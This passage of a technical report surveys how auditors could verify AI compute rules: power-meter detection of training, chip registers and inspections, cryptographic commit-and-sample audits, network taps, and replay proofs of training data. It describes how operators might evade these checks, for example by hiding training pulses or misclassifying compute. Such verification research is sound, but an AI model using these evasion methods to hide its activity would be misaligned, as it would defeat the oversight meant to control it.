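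Whether an error of this size is tolerable depends on the rule. If the figure means 6% of all compute, a company that reports a capabilities share of 20% could be at 26%, still far below the 66% in the example without pacing. But the floors of 70% and 25% leave only 5% for capabilities R&D, so a company within the margin of error could be using 11%, more than twice the permitted amount.

Legal penalties for false reports would not eliminate every risk. Dean and Larsen mention deception by executives and conspiracies hidden from the leadership. They also expect companies to exploit ambiguities without openly lying, above all by using compute outside their own fleet or classifying capabilities work as something else. They therefore recommend that each disclosure explicitly deny both practices, which gives the auditor a specific claim to check. The balance cannot detect misclassified work, because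 moving a job between categories leaves the total unchanged.

### Rules that totals cannot verify

Many proposed rules do not concern amounts of compute. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Its sample rules would allow developers to run only approved models, even internally, and would ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects that neither a model's total training compute nor the split between training and inference would be sufficient evidence against covert development or deployment. A company could use exactly the required share of its compute to serve customers and still break both rules, for instance by serving an unapproved model to fraudsters.

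Cankaya therefore wants evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass on the monitored chips. This is much more demanding, and he asks his readers whether it is too ambitious. A well-checked total may be enough for a rule that sets a limit or a share. Dean and Larsen's ledger could also support some finer checks, since it records the model and user for most types of job, but the developer writes it. Cankaya wants devices on the network cables to capture the evidence, so that it does not depend on the developer's records.

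Restrictions on research are especially hard to verify from compute totals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. The 6% margin in the worked balance could fit almost 19,000 such projects. Scher adds that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier also need larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

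### What a power meter can measure

A power meter owned by the auditor provides evidence that does not pass through the developer's software. Since every operation uses energy, the energy total might seem to limit how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), tests this idea with a simple model:

P = r × F + P₀

The metered power is P = rF + P₀, where r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second and P₀ is the overhead, such as cooling and the power that idle chips draw. The auditor sees only P. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. The same reading can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

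The researchers express the resulting uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the power record, divided by the amount the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format. Measurements on A100 chips gave a β of 1.16 in the worst case. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. When the schedule had to use the same total energy as honest work, β was still at least 0.41. Further restrictions, such as letting the auditor re-run the declared work under the observed operating conditions, reduced β to 0.059 in the most restricted case.

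That last value is close to Dean and Larsen's 6%, but it is a share of peak capacity, which chips do not reach in practice. The 100,000 chips in the worked balance have a peak capacity of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. If the same β applied to them, the meter could miss up to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the margin in the balance. The calculation is designed to overestimate, so the true amount may be smaller. It also assumes a perfect meter, and it assumes that the declared work ran, which the auditor has to establish by other means.

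A meter may be better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because the system keeps adding and removing users' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), uses this difference to look for training in a data centre that has declared only inference as its main work.

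The researchers had no power records from a real facility, so they simulated them. In each simulated data centre, one main workload, either training or inference, took 90% of the peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The detection software used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to search five-minute records for a regular pulse and follow it as it sped up or slowed down. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of the training runs when the operator did nothing to hide them. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the runs with a steady pulse, but only 23% when the pulse drifted moderately.

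The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. If the meter filters out fast changes before sampling, it needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover all the frequencies searched. The quarter-hourly readings used for many electricity bills would not show the pulse.

Detection was less reliable against an operator that knew the method and tried to evade it. The researchers tested eight evasion strategies at various strengths, making 46 settings in all. In 43 of these settings, the software still detected at least 95% of the runs. The most effective strategy they found hid training in 73% of the five-minute records. Over a whole day of observation, the auditor would still have caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In an experiment with a very small language model,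 training with this strategy needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody yet knows whether the increase is similar for frontier models.

Testing a whole day's records together also protects honest operators, because testing each of the 288 five-minute records separately would produce about three false alarms a day at every compliant data centre.

The main weakness of these results is that they come from simulations. The training part of the model uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real power records. In a real facility, other regular work, such as processing a large batch of documents, could set off the alarm. The meter's readings also do not show whether a pulse comes from a forbidden run or a permitted one, which limits the meter's use at sites where the developer trains models openly. It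 is more useful where the ledger lists only inference, because a training-like pulse there gives the auditor a specific time and place to check in the records.

### Chips missing from the register

Better logs or meters cannot make up for an incomplete register. If a chip is missing from the register, the audit leaves out its capacity, its jobs and its idle hours, so the accounts still balance. If the developer in the worked example had another 10,000 chips at an unlisted site, those chips could deliver 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 90 days. This is more than the 6% margin, and none of it would appear as unexplained compute.

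A developer may innocently omit compute used outside the audited data centre. For example, the declared compute for the Allen Institute's training cluster would have matched the cluster's capacity even without the synthetic data generation on the Frontier supercomputer. A developer's register therefore has to include chips that the developer rents, borrows or uses through a contractor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that cloud providers would probably need a platform for sharing their records, because a company can use several providers at once.

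War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that data centres and their power sources are visible infrastructure, and that an agreement could require them to produce logs "once identified". Large sites are easier to identify than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* compares several treaty proposals, three of which would regulate clusters above a certain speed. One sets the threshold at 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s), another at 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s), and the third at only 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers and could be in almost any office building.

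A register of such small clusters would probably have to start at the chip factory. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends one such proposal, Plan A. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Critics have called the idea a "global panopticon", while the article compares it to how the United States tracks addictive medicines. The main advantage for an auditor is being able to check the register against an independent total, the number of chips leaving the factories. Chips sold before the register began would still be missing from it until somebody found them.

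Rented chips show how uncertain capacity estimates are. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies obtained more than a third of their country's AI compute by remote access to chips elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a new model and puts the share at about a fifth as of November. On 16 November, BIS issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States. Licence applications will create new records of who uses which chips, but only for arrangements above that threshold.

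To find secret projects, Scher relies on whistleblowers, intelligence services, interviews with researchers and international search warrants, none of which is an accounting method. An auditor should therefore report the balance, with its margin of error, as a finding about the registered chips, and state separately any evidence that the register is complete.

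## Random inspection of chips and workload records

The balance of capacity and declared work is only as reliable as the chip register and the workload ledger. An auditor can test both by random sampling. Inspecting chips can reveal training that the developer never declared, and inspecting records shows whether the developer described its declared jobs accurately.

### Shavit's chip inspections

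In Shavit's 2023 design, the chips' built-in software saves snapshots of the model weights at random moments. The developer keeps a training transcript of every run, which includes the data in order, the code and settings, and intermediate weights. A directory that starts at the chip factories records who owns each chip, so the auditor has a complete list to sample from.

One chip holds only a fragment of a large model, so a snapshot reveals little. However, the fragment is the almost inevitable result of one particular training history. The developer has to supply a transcript that leads to that fragment, and replaying parts of the transcript shows whether it does. The chip either stores a hash of each snapshot in memory that only the built-in software can write to, or sends the hash to a server that the auditor trusts and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

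The developer reports all the hashes, and the auditor then picks chips at random and inspects them physically. An inspector checks each chip's serial number against the list, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A matching serial number also shows that the developer has not secretly resold the chip. A developer that does not want inspectors in its data centre could send the servers to a neutral site.

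Remote reports alone would not be enough, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find.

The snapshots slow training because the other chips in a run may have to wait whenever one pauses. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a run on 25,000 chips will be interrupted 2,500 times a day, or about every 35 seconds. Shavit would also exempt some chips, because many already in use in 2023 lacked the necessary security features and others do unrelated work, such as climate modelling, that the software cannot reliably tell apart from training. His guarantee therefore applies only to the remaining chips.

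### How many chips to inspect

Equation 1 in Shavit's paper gives the number of chips that the auditor must inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect per period.
- p is the desired chance of detection (P in the basic detection formula).
- H is the compute threshold in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
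- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

Take a threshold of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a developer with 100,000 H100s. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, each chip saves 0.1 snapshots a day, and the auditor wants a 90% chance of detection. At its peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The run therefore needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,820 chips for the month, which is 3.8% of the stock. A chip that works on it throughout has a 1 − e^(−3) = 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot. A randomly drawn chip will therefore contain evidence 3.6% of the time, and

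s = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62

Sixty-two chips a month come to about 758 a year, but Shavit's table gives 771. The 771 figure matches a year-long run on only 314 chips.

The calculation assumes that the hidden run uses every chip at its peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and about 24 inspections a month would be enough. If snapshots were less frequent, with one every 100 days on average, the auditor would have to inspect about 231 chips a month.

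The guarantee only covers runs of at least twice the threshold. Only snapshots taken after the first H FLOP are evidence of a violation, because a developer that stopped there would have complied, so a run that barely exceeds H leaves little evidence. In the example, the auditor has a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The chance falls to about 68% at 1.5 times the threshold and about 21% at 1.1 times, if the excess work occupies correspondingly fewer chips. Shavit suggests that missing a violation of less than double the limit may not matter much, because models improve slowly with additional compute, but a run just over a legal threshold still violates it. An auditor who wants the same confidence at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can halve H in the equation, which raises the sample to about 126 chips a month.

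The required sample grows with the number of chips the developer owns. This may seem to contradict the basic detection formula, in which the size of the frame does not matter. But that formula assumes that a fixed share of the units is defective. Here the hidden run has a fixed size, so it takes up a smaller share of a larger stock. Shavit's table shows the effect in inspections per year:

| Threshold in FLOP | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
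|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

The empty cell marks a run that 1,000 chips could not finish within a year. For a threshold of 9.9 × 10^24, the auditor has to inspect just under 0.8% of any large stock of chips every year.

A developer gains little by using fewer chips for a longer time. Each inspection is less likely to find one of the chips used in the run, but the auditor has time for more inspections. In Shavit's calculations, the chance of detection falls by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. Several companies could instead each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposes countering this by treating all their chips as one stock, which requires a larger sample.

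### How many inspectors the world would need

Shavit applied the equation to the whole world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP. Detecting a run with 90% probability within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

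No international register counts the world's AI chips, so an update for 2026 has to assume a total. The number of inspectors needed depends on the chips' combined speed. Shavit's stock was equivalent to 30 million H100s, which gives 7.7 inspectors per million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 15 million H100-equivalents would require about 116 inspectors, 60 million about 464, and 100 million about 773. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a tenth as many inspectors would be enough. A single fleet of 200,000 H100s, the number of chips in one of Cankaya's 2026 examples, would require about 1,540 inspections a year, or fewer than two full-time inspectors.

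The weakest assumption is that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day, which nobody has tried. If a proper search for tampering took a day per chip, inspections would need about four times as many inspectors. The estimate also leaves out the staff and computers needed to check the transcripts.

### Commit first, sample later

Workload records are easier to sample than chips because nobody has to visit them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that companies already save logs of their jobs and experiments all the time, so giving inspectors a comprehensive view would probably only require read-only access to these logs and to company communications. This would be cheap and quick. But a developer can edit its own logs before an inspector opens them, so the order of the steps matters:

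1. The developer records its jobs and hands over hashes of the records by a fixed deadline.
2. After the deadline, a random number that neither side could predict or control becomes public.
3. An agreed formula turns this number into a list of records to inspect.
4. The developer produces the records, and the auditor checks them against the hashes and then against other evidence.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) contains such a formula, for a network in which strangers run AI models on one another's computers. The formula hashes each job's receipt together with the public random number to give a value between 0 and 1. If the value is below the job's published audit rate, say 0.01, the job is audited. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator cannot secretly audit fewer jobs or spare the workers it favours. Jobs without a receipt go to a dispute process, so withholding a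 receipt does not avoid scrutiny.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same order to the training itself, for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to a hash of every training step's record before the random draw, and the auditor replays the steps drawn. Each hash includes a secret random number (a salt), so the auditor can't confirm a guess about a record's contents by hashing it. Only the replay can show that the computation took place.

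A single altered step remains hard to find. If a provider changed one step out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would include it only 3% of the time. Replay may also check some of the steps leading up to a selected one, so the actual chance of detection may differ.

### Cankaya's reference system

The developer still writes the records under this procedure, so Cankaya's 2026 design captures evidence on the network cables. It avoids monitors built into AI chips because new hardware takes years to arrive and nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip has no hidden backdoor. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%.

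A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. In Cankaya's design, taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. They hash all traffic without interpreting it and send only the hashes to the auditor. The developer keeps the content, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest stating what each series of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer's request.

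The auditor later selects a random sample of hashes to check. The developer enters the matching content into a sealed environment, a small set of computers inside the data centre with no uncontrolled connection to the outside. These computers check the content against the hashes, re-run the declared computation and compare the result with the recorded traffic. They then check that the job followed the rules, for instance that it used an approved model. If everything is in order, the auditor may learn only which hashes passed.

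For an exact re-run, the developer must have recorded the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how it split the work across chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during inference.

Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The sealed environment therefore has at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party, so that the developer and auditor do not have to trust the same chip. No result leaves the environment until their outputs match. The developer also receives a copy of everything the taps send out and recomputes the hashes to make sure they contain no stolen secrets.

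Both sides need to trust the parts that direct the traffic, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre and links that carry light in only one direction. These parts contain no computing logic, so both sides can inspect them. Both sides also need to trust the guards, cameras and sensors that protect the equipment. The auditor must be confident that no significant amount of data bypasses the taps, for example through radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya considers it far more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

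The complete system exists only as a design. Ordinary network taps are mature products, and Deutsche Börse uses 60 tapping and timestamping devices to monitor its exchange network in Frankfurt. But engineers have not tested Cankaya's arrangement of mutually distrusting processors against attacks. The device that removes hidden messages from network traffic exists only as a reprogrammed commercial switch, which he considers too vulnerable for a treaty. Nobody mass-produces shielding or power-line filters suited to this purpose. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss methods such as recomputation, cryptographic proofs and analog sensors, so work on several components is under way.

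Training runs are even harder to check this way than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can serve customers largely on its own, so the traffic at its boundary is modest and consists mainly of readable requests and answers. Chips that train a model together exchange huge volumes of numbers over internal networks, so the auditor would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap these much faster links, perhaps checking only a random selection at any moment. The system could therefore confirm that chips declared for inference really did inference sooner than it could verify a training run.

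Cankaya's alternative to the sealed environment is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In his example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. With 100 GPUs set aside for proofs, the developer could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If all of them pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules, which could still be almost 5 million answers a day. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that compute rules for training still depend on self-reporting because no technical method of verification exists. They cite recent assessments that zero-knowledge proofs are promising but currently impractical at frontier scale.

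### Sampling in proportion to compute

Sampling random chip-hours instead of random jobs makes large runs easy to select and prevents a developer from hiding a mislabelled run among thousands of trivial jobs. Each job's chance of selection is proportional to its chip-hours. Splitting a run into pieces therefore does not reduce the chance of selecting some part of it, and adding small jobs barely reduces that chance because they add little to the total chip-hours.

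The audit-rate formula from *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* can produce a similar sample, because the rate can differ from job to job. If an auditor wants about 30 audits from a ledger of 201 million chip-hours, the rate would be one audit per 6.7 million chip-hours. The auditor would be certain to audit any job larger than that, such as a 30-day run on 25,000 chips.

Random inspection is well suited to checking how developers classify their compute. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier companies probably track their compute meticulously to manage costs, but have more difficulty sorting it into categories. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week. An auditor could pick weeks at random from the whole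 year, so that the company could not choose a favourable one, and then sample projects within those weeks in proportion to their compute.

Suppose the auditor examines 30 projects drawn in this way and 5% of the compute is misclassified. The chance that every draw misses it is 0.95^30, or 21%. If 10% is misclassified, the chance is 0.90^30, or 4%. In the 100,000-chip example from the previous section, 5% of the verified workloads would be 10 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold. The auditor would need 59 draws to reduce the risk of missing that much compute from 21% to below 5%.

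*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives similar figures for audits of whether a company's staff understand research done by AI systems. In its table, a problem that affects 5% of projects has a 50% chance of being detected with 14 audits, 90% with 45 and 99% with 90.

When safety research also improves a model's capabilities, the auditor may have to use judgement to decide whether a project is misclassified. An auditor who recognises only half of the misclassified compute has a 47% chance of finding none of it in 30 draws.

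A random sample of chip-hours would almost never include a very small job, such as one that adds prohibited documents to a training corpus. To catch such jobs, the auditor can divide the ledger into groups by job size or type and draw some jobs from each (a stratified sample). Comprehension Audits recommends choosing some projects at random or by stratified sampling so that auditors can track trends, while leaving them considerable discretion to pursue suspicious projects. The auditor should report results for the sampled and suspicious projects separately, because the share of violations among suspicious projects is weak evidence about the company as a whole.

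### When detection deters

An audit does not have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. Cankaya cites the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for the condition under which a covert adversary will comply:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If 5% of compute is in violation, 30 random draws have a 79% chance of detecting it, so the penalty must be at least 1.27 times the gain to deter the violation. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be ten times the gain, but raising the chance from 79% to 96% reduces it only to 1.04 times. Once an audit has a good chance of finding a violation, a regulator may therefore achieve more by making the penalty credible than by paying for a larger sample. This reasoning fails if no realistic penalty exceeds the gain, which a state might believe of a decisive military advantage.

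Repeated audits increase the chance of detection if the violation continues and each audit draws a new sample. Monthly audits that each have a 20% chance of detecting a violation would find a year-long one 93% of the time. Under Cankaya's system, an auditor can also re-examine stored evidence with better software, so a developer has to anticipate tests that do not exist yet. Shavit similarly suggests that auditors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. However, Cankaya warns that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system, practise evading it in private, and then attempt only the methods that had worked reliably.

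### Fault or fraud

When a replay gives a different result from the record, the developer may have lied about the job, but a memory error or a flaw in the auditor's software could also be responsible. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The audit loses much of its deterrent effect if developers can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but if the auditor treats every mismatch as a violation, false accusations could destroy the agreement. Cankaya compares the danger of false accusations to the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

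False accusations also weaken deterrence directly, because an honest developer then risks the penalty too. Deterrence depends on the difference between a cheater's chance of punishment and an honest developer's. If a cheater faces a 90% chance and an honest developer 30%, honesty reduces the risk by only 60 percentage points, and the penalty has to be 1.67 times the gain from cheating to deter it.

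A second, independent test can make it much clearer whether a developer cheated. Suppose one developer in 20 cheats, and a first check raises an alarm for 90% of cheaters and 10% of honest developers. After an alarm, the chance that the developer cheated is only 32%. If the developer also fails a slower test, which 90% of cheaters but only 1% of honest developers fail, the chance rises to 98%. The tests have to be independent because the second failure adds almost no evidence if the same faulty chip caused both.

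Both sides therefore need to know, before the first real audit, how often honest work fails and why. Cankaya proposes tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, followed by an agreed series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends in a finding of technical error or malice. He leaves the details of the investigation open, partly because they are political. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* settles some of them in advance through an audit contract for each model. The contract specifies the weights, software and permitted hardware, how to compare results, how long to keep the evidence and how to appeal.

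Under Cankaya's system, a malicious auditor could leak one bit of secret information by making its own computer fail at a chosen moment, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate the auditor.

Missing evidence needs a stricter rule, because a cheating developer would discard a record if losing it carried a smaller penalty than the violation it documented. In Cankaya's design, a developer that cannot produce a record matching its hash fails the challenge, whereas a replay that gives a different result leads to an investigation. Shavit would investigate a developer that reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. Because hardware breaks and files become corrupted, developers would need backup copies and proof of disposal.

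## Testing whether the declared data produced the model

A developer can hand over a complete dataset that matches its earlier hash and still have trained the model on something else. The files look the same whether the developer used all of them, skipped half or added undeclared documents. An auditor needs evidence from the training itself to connect the dataset to the model.

An auditor could repeat the whole training run and compare the resulting model with the original, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this often would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. Practical methods therefore check parts of the run, and most of them start from the training transcript.

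### Proof of learning and proof of training data

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way for a model's owner to show that it did the training, for example in a dispute over a stolen model. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints) and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition. A log is valid if every recorded step satisfies

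d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

θᵢ denotes the weights at one checkpoint, xᵢ the training data used next, g the training rule, d a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and ε the tolerance. If the owner started from an existing model, Jia and colleagues also require a proof for that model and for each model before it, back to random initial weights.

Their aim is to make forging a proof take at least as much compute as training the model. That is not enough for an audit of data, because a developer can do all the computation of training on forbidden data and then lie about what it used. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter standard, proof of training data. An honest developer must pass with high probability, and a false claim about the data must fail with high probability even if the developer uses all the compute available to it to support the lie. The auditor can also use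 such a proof to calculate the training compute from the size of the dataset.

Forged transcripts have passed verification under some early schemes, including the original proof of learning. Choi and colleagues designed their protocol to defeat all the forgery methods published by 2023.

### The protocol step by step

The developer gives the auditor the full training transcript, in which the data between two checkpoints forms a segment. The auditor then takes these steps:

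1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model under audit.
2. Hash the dataset, together with a short random number from the developer, to obtain a seed. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become validation data, which the developer must leave out of the training.
3. Check that the first checkpoint matches the starting weights from the seed.
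4. Test every segment on a small random sample of its data for signs that the model trained on it.
5. Replay the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and compare the resulting weights with the reported checkpoints.

The seed depends on the dataset, so changing a single character gives a completely different data order and starting point. Because a developer has to fix the data before it knows which weights each item will update, it can't pick a convenient starting point or write data that steers the weights toward a chosen result. Choi and colleagues argue informally, without proving it, that finding a false starting point that leads to the right model would take an impractical number of attempts.

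The fourth step relies on an effect that, as far as they know, nobody had documented before. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. For a data item d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on validation data − loss on d

A positive M means the model predicts the item better than comparable text it has never seen. On average, M is highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the item, and then declines. If a developer invents a checkpoint, the data that supposedly led to it will not show this peak.

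The effect is too noisy to rely on for one item, so the auditor pools many. For each sampled item, the auditor checks whether M rose by more than the median for data from the whole run. If the segment had nothing to do with the checkpoint, about half the items would pass. Chance alone would produce 560 or more passes out of 1,000 less than once in 10,000 tries.

To find out whether the developer skipped some of the declared data, the auditor compares the segment with the validation data. The auditor first finds the range that contains the 10% of validation items with the smallest rise in M. Items that the model trained on should rarely fall in this range. If 2% of the segment's items do, the developer can have skipped at most about 2% / 10% = 20% of the segment's items, because skipped items would behave like validation data. The true share may be lower, because some items that the model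 trained on also fall in this range.

### How much added or missing data the tests detect

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints, so each segment had about 490 million tokens. They also tested the memorisation effect on published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 1 billion weights. In the GPT-2 runs, they simulated a developer making undeclared changes.

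| Undeclared change | Amounts tested, as a share of one segment | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding more web text | 50% | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by replay |
| Adding computer code | 5% | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by replay |
| Skipping declared data | 5%, 50% and 95% | The comparison with validation data |

The memorisation test did not detect the additions, because an auditor cannot test the model on items that nobody declared. The auditor used the size of the weight change to identify which segment to replay. A developer could avoid an outlier by adding data to every segment, but then replaying almost any segment would reveal it. The fifth step therefore includes randomly chosen segments.

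The experiments tested additions no smaller than 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, so they don't show whether the protocol could detect less. A file of test questions with a million tokens would make up only 0.2% of a segment. If an auditor also divided Olmo 3's pretraining into 18 segments, 5% of one would be 15 billion tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or the insertion of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

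For the memorisation tests, the auditor calculates the loss on four samples per segment, each 1% of the segment's size. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same item, so the tests use 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%, of the original training compute. If the run has 18 segments, each segment the auditor replays adds about another 5.6%.

The experiments do not show how well the tests would work on a current frontier model. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it appeared weaker near the end of training, when weight updates are smaller. The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit in advance to data that the model writes during the run.

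The auditor also needs the developer's data, weights and code, and suitable hardware for the replay. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that only hashes leave the developer's control until the tests begin.

### Why replay needs a tolerance

Computers round almost every result, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums into thousands of parts, and the order in which it combines them can vary between chips, between software versions and even between runs on the same chip.

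Each difference is tiny, but it changes the weights slightly, which changes the next step, and so on. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image model. After a single replayed step, the replayed model's distance from the original was 0.1% of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points. After they replayed the entire run of 78,000 steps with the same data, order and starting weights, it was about 96%.

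An auditor therefore has to replay short segments and accept small differences. The acceptable error must be larger than that of an honest replay but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Choi and colleagues measure it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the reported checkpoints, and Ŵᵢ is the result of the replay. If the original run and the replay each moved the weights by 10 units but ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The parties can set the tolerance by replaying honestly reported segments several times, ideally on every type of chip that the auditor might use.

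Any alteration that changes the weights by less than the tolerance will pass. Shorter segments allow a stricter tolerance but require more checkpoints, which are large. One copy of Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes.

### Exact replay

If the developer and the auditor can make every calculation round in the same way, they need no tolerance, and the auditor can compare hashes. In 2021, the deterministic mode in standard training software reduced Jia and colleagues' whole-run error for ResNet-20 only from 96% to 57%, and made the model more than one percentage point less accurate. It did not reduce the error for the larger ResNet-50.

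By 2026, exact replay worked for much larger models. *ReplayAudit* reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Besides the weights, the method restores the optimiser's running averages (which influence the size of each update), the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. An honest replay from a checkpoint without these would produce a different result.

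A deterministic run can still give different results on another type of chip. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 1.61 billion weights whose training steps anyone can reproduce exactly on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that performs every sum in a fixed order, which makes it somewhat slower. Where chips treat extremely small numbers differently, the software makes them all match the least capable one. The order of the data does not depend on how many chips take part, so one machine can replay a step that a cluster performed.

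Donaghy and colleagues argue that methods with a tolerance could miss a backdoor, because a few data points are enough to insert one. Exact replay would reveal even a single undeclared item, but only if the auditor replays the step that used it. Replaying later steps does not help because, as *ReplayAudit* notes, a developer can tamper with one step and then compute all the following ones correctly from the altered weights. Donaghy and colleagues published all the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and they want many volunteers to replay individual steps until they have covered the whole run. A commercial developer is unlikely to publish this much. Full coverage also takes at least as much compute as the original training, so an auditor of a frontier model would have to rely on a sample.

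Determinism slows training much more in some setups than in others. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can reduce training throughput by up to 37.9%. Its improved scheduling makes the backward pass of the attention layers, one of the slowest parts, up to 1.28 times as fast as the previous deterministic version. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) gives a total overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. When developers split individual layers across chips, as is common for very large models, the available deterministic settings reduce the speed of communication between those chips by 64–89%. The paper proposes custom software for this case.

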